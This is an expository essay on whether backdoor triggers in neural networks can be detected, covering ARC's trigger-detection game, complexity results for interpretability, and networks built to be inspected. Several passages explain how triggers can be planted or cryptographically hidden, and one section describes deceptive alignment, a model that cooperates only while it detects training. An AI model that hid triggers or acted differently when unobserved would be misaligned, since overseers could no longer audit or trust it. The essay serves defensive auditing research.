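Some architectures make hidden triggers detectable. One example is a unit that sees one 3 by 3 window of black-or-white pixels and can apply any rule to it. The rule is a table with 512 entries. An attacker who changes the answer on the trigger also changes it for every image with the same window, so that window must be rare, appearing in at most a fraction ε of images. The defender can flag any input whose window is that rare, which always catches the trigger. False alarms occur on at most 512ε of ordinary images, so the overall failure rate is at most 256ε, or about 0.026 percent for ε = 10⁻⁶. The theorem's lower bound for a VC dimension of 512 is almost the same.

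This defence follows from local connectivity, but it works only when there are few possible windows. With 256 shades of grey, almost every exact window is rare, so the defender would flag nearly everything.

Christiano and colleagues found a similar defence for decision trees. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach a leaf whose path tests k different bits. An exception that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path, so the defender can flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

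Suppose a tree may have up to 1,000 leaves, the defender accepts a failure rate of 1 percent, and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰. The defender then flags any input whose path tests 17 or more different bits. Each leaf at the end of such a path receives fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary inputs, so with at most 1,000 leaves, the rule falsely flags less than 1 percent of ordinary inputs.

To see why the rule catches triggers, suppose the trigger's path has k questions in the original tree and k* in the altered one. The two trees differ on every input that follows both paths, and these make up at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. The trees can differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so k + k* is at least 34. Because the trigger is a random input, more than 99 percent of the time its path in the original tree has at most 16 questions. Its path in the altered tree then has at least 18, and the defender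 flags it.

This takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, because the defender doesn't run any other inputs. A defence based on learning is also possible for these trees, but it requires many evaluations. But the depth rule depends on the input distribution. If input bits are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, a long path no longer implies a rare input.

### The open question about shallow circuits

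Christiano and colleagues ask whether shallow circuits can conceal an exception, as general circuits can but small decision trees cannot. They consider Boolean circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so doubling the inputs adds a fixed number of layers.

Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all such circuits, so the defence based on learning can't be used. But the impossibility proof covers polynomial-size circuits with no limit on depth, so it doesn't settle the shallow case. If shallow circuits were efficiently defendable, limiting a network's depth would give auditors a guarantee that limiting its parameters does not. The defence would also work for any architecture that we can efficiently rewrite as shallow circuits, including some theoretical models of transformers.

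Checking every gate in a shallow circuit for combinations of inputs that would be unlikely on random data can miss a hidden trigger. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which Christiano and colleagues describe. For 16 bits, the original formula outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The altered formula gives the same answer for every input except fifteen ones followed by a zero. It reuses the last bit throughout, so on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight, and the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single gate. Simplifying the altered formula exposes a part that outputs 1 only when the first fifteen bits are all ones, which happens once in 32,768 random inputs. A defence may therefore have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

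### Triggers that arise in training

In the game, somebody plants the exception at a random input. Christiano and colleagues are more concerned about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating.

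They point out that the analogy fails because the theorem assumes a random trigger. The inputs on which a trained network misbehaves depend on its architecture and training data, and possibly on its own reasoning about its situation, so the theorem's guarantee for random inputs no longer applies. Learning new copies may also reproduce the problem, because a similar learning process created the deceptive model. If the copies misbehave on the same input, they will agree with the original network and the defender will not flag anything.

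Christiano and colleagues therefore prefer defences that use the structure of the computation, as the depth rule for decision trees does. They call these mechanistic defences. If a deceptive model has a mechanism for inferring that it is no longer in training, that mechanism should be active on the trigger and inactive on most ordinary inputs. A defender who could recognise this pattern wouldn't need the trigger to be random. However, Christiano and colleagues had very few examples of mechanistic defences, and none for neural networks.

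The Alignment Research Center considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the cryptographic concealment in its impossibility proof, but trained networks are already hard to read without it. An auditor may have access to the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Extra information would help in the proof too, where a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. The center suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see a record of the attacker's computation, the attacker has limited computing power, or the original function has to be learned from data.

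### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

The centre's later work has mostly moved from catching triggers as they arrive to estimating in advance how often a rare behaviour would occur. Wu and Hilton tried this on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), for outputs too unlikely to appear in random samples. Searching for inputs that produce the output worked best, followed by extrapolating from the network's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. Hilton explained in his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) that a failure that is rare in testing can become common when conditions change, as with a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

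The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why knowing a network's structure could reduce the computation needed for such estimates. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random tests. An auditor who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million tests in total.

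The centre has turned this into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, for any architecture and any setting of the parameters, there is an explanation of the network's structure, not much longer than the list of parameters, that can be used to estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same amount of time. The estimate has to be mechanistic, a term the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a yes-or-no network with 16-bit inputs answers yes to all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate that it always answers yes. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of zero, and has no structural reason to expect more, would count only those 100 and estimate the share of yes answers at 100/65,536. The explanation may be as large and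 incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method for fully connected networks with random weights. It approximates the distribution of values in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, instead of running inputs through the network. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With about as many operations as N random tests require, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent.

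These results depend on the architecture as well as on the random weights. The theoretical advantage over sampling holds for networks of fixed depth with wide enough layers. Matching sampling when depth grows in proportion to width is still an open problem. Training also creates dependencies between units that the method doesn't track, so it can't yet estimate how often a trained network will misbehave.

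Even a perfect estimate might not expose every trigger. A network's trigger could be something that nobody can produce yet, such as the prime factors of a particular very large number. This trigger would be so improbable under any input distribution an auditor could write down that the estimate would give no useful warning.

The Alignment Research Center also hopes to explain why a trained network behaves unusually at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the centre's guiding idea, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that a behaviour very unlikely to arise by chance must have a structural reason. If that reason is deliberately hidden, it could be impossible to find efficiently in the finished weights, so the centre plans to watch training and record each structure as it forms. The work closest to the defender's task in the game, detecting that a particular input has activated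 the wrong mechanism, is mostly on hold. The researcher who wrote the overview cannot explain how such detection would work and doubts that anyone else at the centre can.

Finding the explanations may be the hardest part. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that any method would have to decide how much of a limited explanation to devote to each aspect of a network's behaviour, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply claims that the centre's newer plan no longer requires solving this problem. Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than even chance that they can be found without much more difficulty than training the network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance of reaching the centre's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 percent.

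## Are constrained networks easier to explain and verify from their weights?

An auditor who can read the weights sometimes has a much easier job than one who can only send queries. For example, queries can't feasibly rule out a trigger like the one in the 199-parameter detector of grey windows. But the biases in the detector's first layer are the nine shades of the trigger, with plus and minus signs, so someone with the weights can read them off. Most networks don't store their exceptions so plainly. Complexity theory measures the auditor's work more generally, by how fast the running time of the best possible method grows with the size of the network.

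### Four questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared several kinds of model by how hard it is to answer standard questions about them. The inputs are lists of bits, and the output is yes or no. For a given model and input, we can ask:

- **Smallest change:** how few bits can we flip to change the output?
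- **Checking a reason:** if we fix certain bits, does the output stay the same whatever the other bits are?
- **Smallest reason:** what is the smallest set of bits that fixes the output in this way?
- **Counting:** if we fix certain bits, how many settings of the others give a yes?

Checking a reason comes closest to a search for hidden behaviour. If we fix the pixels of a stop sign and let the rest of the image vary, any image that changes the answer contains a trigger. We could then count such images to find out how common they are.

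A perceptron, the simplest network, compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Suppose it outputs yes if 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 5, and all four bits are 1, for a total of 10. Flipping a leaves 6, which is still a yes, but flipping a and b leaves 3, so the smallest change that reverses the output is two bits. Fixing a at 1 guarantees a total of only 4, while fixing a and b guarantees 7, so the smallest set of bits that guarantees a yes also has two. Taking the bits in order of weight finds both the smallest change and the smallest set for a perceptron of any size. Counting the inputs that produce a yes is harder, because it depends on how many combinations of weights reach the threshold (here, 9 of the 16).

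A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge again. In the version Barceló and colleagues studied, no path tests the same bit twice. This makes it easy to count by working backwards from the leaves, but finding the smallest reason is hard even for ordinary decision trees.

| Question | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
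| Checking a reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the problems with other labels, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution, such as a set of bits to flip, is quick to check. For a coNP-complete problem, a proposed counterexample is quick to check. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed solution can be coNP-complete. The #P-complete problems require counting solutions, and theorists believe they are harder still.

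Multilayer networks are hard to analyse because ReLU units can act as logic gates. ReLU(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 only if x and y are both 1. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and finding an input that makes the network output 1 means finding values that make the formula true.

The questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so keeping a network shallow doesn't make them easy. Finding a small change is hard for networks with 6 layers and for networks with 36, but Barceló and colleagues found that it is strictly harder with 36, under an assumption from complexity theory and with limits on the precision of the weights.

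### What local windows save

These results apply to fully connected networks. If a unit can receive only k binary inputs, the auditor can run it on all 2^k combinations and record the outputs in a table. The table contains the answers to all four questions, no matter how complicated the unit's rule is. A 3 by 3 window of black-or-white pixels has 512 combinations, but each further layer widens the window.

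| Layers of 3 by 3 windows | Pixels in the window | Cases to check | Time at a billion cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 512 | Less than a microsecond |
| 2 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 49 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 days |
| 4 | 81 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 77 million years |

The number of cases per unit depends on the depth but not on the image size. For any fixed depth, the work per unit is therefore constant, which counts as a complete solution in complexity theory, but after four layers the constant is too large to be practical.

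Local windows can also help an auditor check a network's final decision if the input is one-dimensional. Suppose each site on the ring of 16 bits produces a score from its window of three, and the network outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. To find the highest total that any input can produce, the auditor can go round the ring one site at a time, keeping only the highest total so far for each setting of the last two bits. With eight cases per site and four possible starting pairs of bits, this takes 512 steps, compared with 65,536 possible inputs. With 32 sites it takes 1,024 steps, compared with 4.3 billion inputs. If the highest total is below the threshold, the auditor has proved that no trigger exists.

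The same method fails for images. Going through a 32 by 32 image row by row, the auditor would have to keep a best total for every setting of the last two rows, whose 64 bits have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ settings.

### When small parts add up to a hard problem

A model built from small, simple parts can still be hard to analyse as a whole. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves this for ensembles, which are models that decide by a vote among smaller models. The four questions remain intractable for an ensemble even if every member is tiny.

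For example, suppose each member reads three bits and votes yes unless those bits form one forbidden combination, and the ensemble outputs yes only if every member votes yes. An auditor can understand any one member by checking eight cases. But deciding whether any input makes the ensemble output yes is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. Each member's three bits may come from anywhere in the input, so the auditor can't work through neighbouring sites in order, as they could on the ring.

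Reducing the number of models in an ensemble makes it easier to explain in some cases. An input reaches one leaf in each decision tree, so three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, and an auditor can check them all. Bassan and colleagues proved that several kinds of explanation are tractable for ensembles of a few trees but intractable for ensembles of just two linear models. Suppose one model votes yes if a weighted sum is at least 1,000,000, the other votes yes if the same sum is at most 1,000,000, and the ensemble needs both votes. To find an input that gives a yes, the auditor has to find weights that add up to exactly 1,000,000. With many large weights, no known method does this quickly in every case.

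Additive models avoid some of these problems by processing each input separately. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the outputs. If the model is a classifier, it then compares the total with a threshold. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares neural additive models with ordinary networks and with additive models made of splines, which are smooth curves built from polynomial pieces.

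| Question | Ordinary network | Additive, few possible values per input | Additive networks, continuous inputs | Additive splines, continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Hard | Polynomial | Hard | Polynomial |
| Checking a reason | Hard | Polynomial | Hard | Polynomial |
| Smallest reason | Hard | Polynomial | Hard, but less so | Polynomial |
| Counting | Hard | Hard unless the weights are coarse | Hard | Hard |
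| Does an input ever matter? | Hard | Hard | Hard | Polynomial |

If each input has only a few possible values, the auditor can run each small network on all of them, as they can run a local unit on its 512 windows. This is impossible with continuous inputs, and most of the advantage over ordinary networks disappears unless the parts are simple curves. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest dividing continuous inputs into a few ranges.

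The last row of the table matters most for hidden behaviour because it concerns all possible inputs rather than just one decision. An input that moves the total by a single point affects the decision only if the other inputs can bring the total within a point of the threshold. Checking this may require searching combinations of all the other inputs, even when each part is easy to read.

### Provable explanations for additive networks

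Additive structure still helps if the auditor can verify the small networks separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision when the other inputs may vary within a set range. The method uses a verifier, a program that can prove that no input in a given range makes a network produce a given output.

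Suppose a model approves a loan with 52 points to spare, and changing each of five inputs could lower the total by at most 60, 40, 20, 10 and 5 points. The last three can all vary, because together they lower the total by at most 35 points. If the second varied too, the total could fall by 75, so the smallest reason consists of the first two inputs. A method that frees inputs in a poor order might start with the second and fourth, which together could lower the total by 50 points. It then couldn't free any others, and would return a reason with three inputs.

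The new method uses the verifier to rank the inputs by how far each can lower the total, then finds the cutoff in that ranking by repeated halving. With 30 inputs, this takes about five checks of the whole model, while a search through all the subsets could take a billion. On breast cancer data, the method found reasons averaging 4 inputs in 36 seconds, while the usual methods took about 635 seconds and returned about 16 inputs. On the FICO HELOC credit applications, it was slower, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 and 250 for the usual methods, but its reasons were smaller.

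Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples from each input's range. This took a few seconds, but only 31 percent of the resulting explanations were valid on one credit dataset and 25 percent on the other, because the samples missed narrow peaks and dips in the curves. An auditor who relies on graphs of a model's parts can therefore be misled, even when every part can be graphed.

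### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

Auditors may also want to know which part of a network produces a behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and the connections between them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find a sufficient circuit, one that gives the same output as the whole network when we remove everything else. Finding one below a given size is NP-complete if it only has to work for one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to work for every input.

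To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose we want to know whether, among 1,000 people, there are ten who all know each other. We build a network whose single input is always 1. It has a layer with a unit for each person, followed by a layer with a unit for each pair who know each other. A pair's unit is active only if both people's units are active, and the network outputs yes if at least 45 pair units are active. Ten people who all know each other form 45 pairs, so a circuit with 57 units (the input, ten people, 45 pairs and the output) can output yes only if such a group exists. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten.

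This network has only four layers, one input and one output, its weights are all 0 or 1, and the circuit is small. Adolfi and colleagues proved that limiting any of these, or the depth and width of the circuit, doesn't make the search tractable. The network can still be very wide. If we limit both its width and its depth, the auditor can try every subset of units, but that is feasible only for tiny networks, because even 20 units have about a million subsets. Finding a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units is also intractable.

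Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal, and it is tractable. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit whose removal the auditor knows would break that behaviour. The auditor can list the units and use repeated halving to find a point where removing every unit above it preserves the behaviour but removing one more breaks it. Such a point must exist because the behaviour survives when no units are removed and fails when all are. The search takes about 20 checks for a million units, but the remaining circuit may still contain many unnecessary units.

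*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes stronger standards. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. Finding such a circuit can take on the order of a million checks for a network with 1,000 components, compared with about ten for a quasi-minimal circuit. Even then, the circuit may be larger than necessary. In the paper's example, a network returns its second input bit, x₂. One circuit has three components, which output x₂, x₁ and x₁, and combines them so that the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. The same network contains another faithful circuit, which recovers x₂ from x₁ and a component that computes whether x₁ and x₂ differ. An auditor who found only this circuit would think that the network's output depends on x₁.

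Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to compare the circuit with the full network over a continuous region of inputs, not just at sample points. In their experiments on image networks, they could certify circuits this way, while circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. However, each check is itself a hard verification problem.

Faster methods exist for language models, such as CircuitLasso, which runs in time polynomial in the size of the model (*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, 2026). But no polynomial-time method can always find the smallest faithful circuit, unless problems believed to be hard can be solved in polynomial time.

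### What shared weights save

Parameter sharing lets an auditor reuse an explanation. In a locally connected layer on a 32 by 32 black-and-white image, the auditor has to check 512 possible windows for each of 1,024 units, or 524,288 cases. In a convolutional layer with one filter, the same 512 cases cover every position.

However, weight sharing alone does not make the four questions tractable. Petersen and Voigtlaender's construction turns any fully connected network into a convolutional one of similar size, so a fast method for analysing all convolutional networks would also work for all fully connected ones.

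Training can also produce approximate weight sharing. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described equivariant circuits in an image classifier, where groups of units detected the same feature, such as a curve, at different angles. The weights between these groups were roughly rotated copies of one another. If two layers each have eight versions of a feature, there are 64 pairs of units to explain. Eight explanations cover them all if only the difference in angle matters. Because the architecture doesn't enforce this symmetry, the auditor should still compare all 64 sets of weights, which is a quick calculation.

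The same reuse can make a component harder to describe. A filter that detects vertical edges may help recognize windows, letters and stickers. Its nine weights show what it computes but not how later layers use the result. The shared block of a looped language model may also do a different job on each pass. This complicates circuit discovery, which, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, usually assumes that each basic part performs exactly one operation.

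Rule 110, one of the elementary cellular automata, is an extreme case. It has local connectivity and as much sharing as possible, and its table can be learned in a minute. Yet mathematicians have proved that applying it repeatedly to a long enough row can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting pattern, so no general method can predict what such a system will eventually do.

### Are trained networks as hard as the worst case?

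The hardness results rule out a fast method that works for every network, but their proofs use artificial networks that encode puzzles we wouldn't expect to find in an image classifier. Training might produce networks with more regular structure, for which ordinary search methods work well.

Some evidence suggests that constrained networks are easier to explain and verify from their weights. Verification is NP-hard, but verifiers have become much faster and now handle small image networks. For additive models, the ranking step could in theory be very slow if two inputs had almost the same effect, but this didn't happen in the experiments.

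The evidence from circuit discovery is less encouraging. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Different search methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of these circuits fail on new inputs. One popular automated method removes components one at a time if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues think it gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would also explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

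I find this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, because a poor search method can fail on an easy problem. It also comes from networks that nobody designed to resist inspection. A developer who wants to hide a trigger can build a hard case, for instance with cryptography, so worst-case difficulty is a better guide to planted triggers than to those that arise in ordinary training.

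## What has been gained and lost by building networks to be inspected?

Several groups have added constraints to networks and measured how much easier the networks become to inspect in practice and how much performance they lose, first with image classifiers and more recently with language models. Worst-case theorems don't provide either measurement.

### Classifiers that add up small windows

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit in the last layer depended on only a small part of the image. The resulting networks, BagNets, score each small window of a photograph separately for every class and then average the scores. The table shows how often the right answer was among the network's top five guesses on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

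| Window | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| Unrestricted ResNet-50 | About 93% |

An auditor can see exactly how much each window contributed to a decision, because the decision is an average of the windows' scores. But the network can't use the arrangement of distant parts. For example, it can't detect whether a face's eyes are above its mouth unless both fit in one window. Each window's score also still comes from a deep network, and an auditor can't test that network on every possible 33 by 33 colour window because there are far too many.

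Small windows also limit the damage that a printed sticker can do, and PatchGuard, a defence that Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, relies on this. If the windows are r pixels wide and start every s pixels, a sticker p pixels wide touches at most (p + r − 1)/s windows along each axis, rounded up. A 224 by 224 image with 17-pixel windows every 8 pixels has 26 by 26 = 676 windows. A 32 by 32 sticker covers 2 percent of the image and touches at most 48/8 = 6 windows along each axis, so it can change at most 36 of the 676 scores. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is larger than the whole image, so the sticker could change every value in the last layer.

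If every score lies between 0 and 1, the sticker can lower the right class's total by at most 36 points and raise a wrong class's by at most 36. So if the right class leads by more than 72 points, no sticker of that size can change the result, wherever it is placed. PatchGuard gets a tighter bound by ignoring the block of windows with the most evidence for a class. This tends to remove the effect of a sticker that produces a lot of evidence for the wrong class.

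This guarantee covers both planted triggers and future attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the network came to respond to the sticker. But it applies to one image at a time and to one compact patch. It doesn't cover a faint tint across the whole picture, because the tint affects every window.

Small receptive fields made a guarantee possible, but accuracy was low. With a BagNet on ImageNet, PatchGuard classified 54.6 percent of ordinary images correctly, and it could guarantee a correct answer under any patch covering 2 percent of the image for only 26.0 percent. A year later, Xiang and colleagues did much better with PatchCleanser, which uses more computation but doesn't limit the receptive field. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of the image, each with a different area covered, so that at least one copy hides the patch completely. The best version reached 83.9 percent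 ordinary accuracy and 62.1 percent guaranteed accuracy against the same size of patch. The group's later PatchCURE brought small receptive fields back into part of the network, mainly to save computation.

### Models whose parts can each be plotted

A BagNet adds up scores for windows, while a neural additive model adds up scores for single inputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β is a constant and fᵢ is the small network for input i. An auditor can plot every fᵢ as a curve. If the curve for a patient's age varies by at most five points, then changing the age alone can never move the total by more than five points, whatever the other inputs are. A trigger that depends on one input has to appear as a spike or a step in that input's curve. A trigger can also combine several inputs, since two small steps may push the total over a threshold together, but both steps will be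 visible.

Building models to be inspected has exposed a fault that nobody planted. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model of pneumonia deaths that assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The data showed this pattern because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Doctors could see the mistake in the model's asthma term and remove it.

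The auditor needs the whole curve for this, since plots drawn from samples can miss narrow dips and peaks, as Bassan and colleagues found.

Additive models can't represent some simple rules. Suppose the right answer is yes only when a patient takes exactly one of two drugs, and the model answers yes when its total reaches a threshold. Let T(a, b) be that total, where a is 1 if the patient takes the first drug and 0 if not, and b is the same for the second drug. Because the effects add, T(1, 0) + T(0, 1) always equals T(0, 0) + T(1, 1). To follow the rule, both totals on the left would have to reach the threshold and both on the right would have to fall below it, but then the two sums couldn't be equal.

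How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced neural additive models, compared them with ordinary networks in 2021. When predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model ranked a patient who died above one who survived 83.0 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent for the ordinary network. For California house prices, the additive model's typical error was about $56,000, compared with about $49,000 for the ordinary network. Location probably explains part of that gap. An additive model has one curve for latitude and another for longitude, so it can't raise its predictions for San Francisco without also raising them elsewhere at the same latitude or longitude.

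Designers can add terms for pairs of inputs and plot each as a heat map, but a model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs. The approach fails for photographs and text, because a single pixel or word means little without its neighbours.

### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost all the weights are nonzero. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has only a few connections for an auditor to follow.

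Forcing most weights to zero shrinks the hypothesis space, though by less than the count of nonzero weights suggests. A thousand dense weights take 16,000 bits at 16 bits each. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, storing it takes about 27 bits, 16 for its value and about 11 for its position. The storage ceiling falls by a factor of about 600 for a network of the same width. But a small dense network with the same number of nonzero weights needs only 16 bits for each, so its ceiling is lower than the wide sparse network's. The hope is that sparse connections make the network easier to read, even where they don't make the hypothesis space smaller.

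Gao and colleagues tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed units to find the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that record to the end of the string.

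Reading a circuit also helped researchers predict failures. The model determines whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model miss the nesting, and it did. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. A mechanistic audit is supposed to reveal failures in advance like this, although here the researchers had already chosen which behaviour to study.

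Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable systems, and they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost". To get around it, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped that change onto the dense model, the dense model also became more likely to use the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

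### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. But he found that the method of removing units could produce circuits that don't match how the full model works.

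One test searched for a circuit that would perform an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". So the search can assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo waved, Mia thanked" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model also did well when both people had the same gender, giving the right word an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits got nearly all of those sentences wrong.

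Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average value. He thinks freezing them may give more faithful but larger circuits.

Hidden behaviours are a further problem that a better search wouldn't solve. A circuit that only has to reproduce ordinary behaviour can leave out the units that respond to a trigger, since they do nothing on ordinary inputs. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of how a model closes strings doesn't show what the model does when it sees a secret password. To find that out, the auditor has to start from the weights, without choosing a task first. Gao and colleagues see some promise in this approach. The four main components of the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. The number for the bracket circuit is about 1,500,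 and they think that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights without choosing a task in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed in a large body of text, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The places a rule described had to account for at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, and the places it excluded could account for no more than 25 percent. The rule also had to work on new text.

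| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The method also depends on the text, because a weight that matters only when a trigger appears will look unimportant if the text doesn't contain the trigger. Setting that weight to zero then changes nothing. An auditor could at least list weights that look unimportant as suspicious, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found many weights with almost no measurable effect in every model.

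### Keeping only a few units active

Sparsity can also apply to activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 hidden units, but only the eight most active at each position pass on their output. This pushes each unit to specialise. In a sample of 20 units, one responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

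A larger test of this used a language model to describe 100 units from the texts that activated them most, then to predict from those descriptions whether each unit would respond to other texts. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 units were enough to keep the probability of the model's next word at 95 percent or more of its original value, and the median circuit had 12 units.

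The model built for inspection needed 8,192 hidden units per layer to match the prediction error of a dense model with 1,024. This adds far less overhead than weight sparsity does, although nobody knows whether the same tradeoff holds for models that do more than generate simple stories.

A good description of every unit would still leave much for an auditor to check. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose eight active units out of 8,192, so a trigger could be an unusual combination of units whose individual descriptions all seem harmless. The test also uses only passages from ordinary stories that activate a unit strongly or not at all, so a unit that detects loud noises and also one rare password would get a nearly perfect score.

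Because the model's real components are known, researchers can also use it to test the tools they apply to ordinary networks. Sparse autoencoders are meant to break a network's activations into meaningful parts, and transcoders are meant to imitate a layer using such parts. Korznikov and colleagues measured how closely each tool's parts matched the true output weights of the units, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder scored 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. An auditor who relies on either tool therefore has only an approximation, even in a small network that suits the tool well.

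### Transformers that can be printed as programs

A stricter constraint makes the whole network readable as code. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs, in which each part of the network reads a few named variables, each with few possible values, and writes its result to a new variable. After training, every attention step becomes a rule for matching one position with another, and every other layer becomes a lookup table. A script then prints the network as a Python program.

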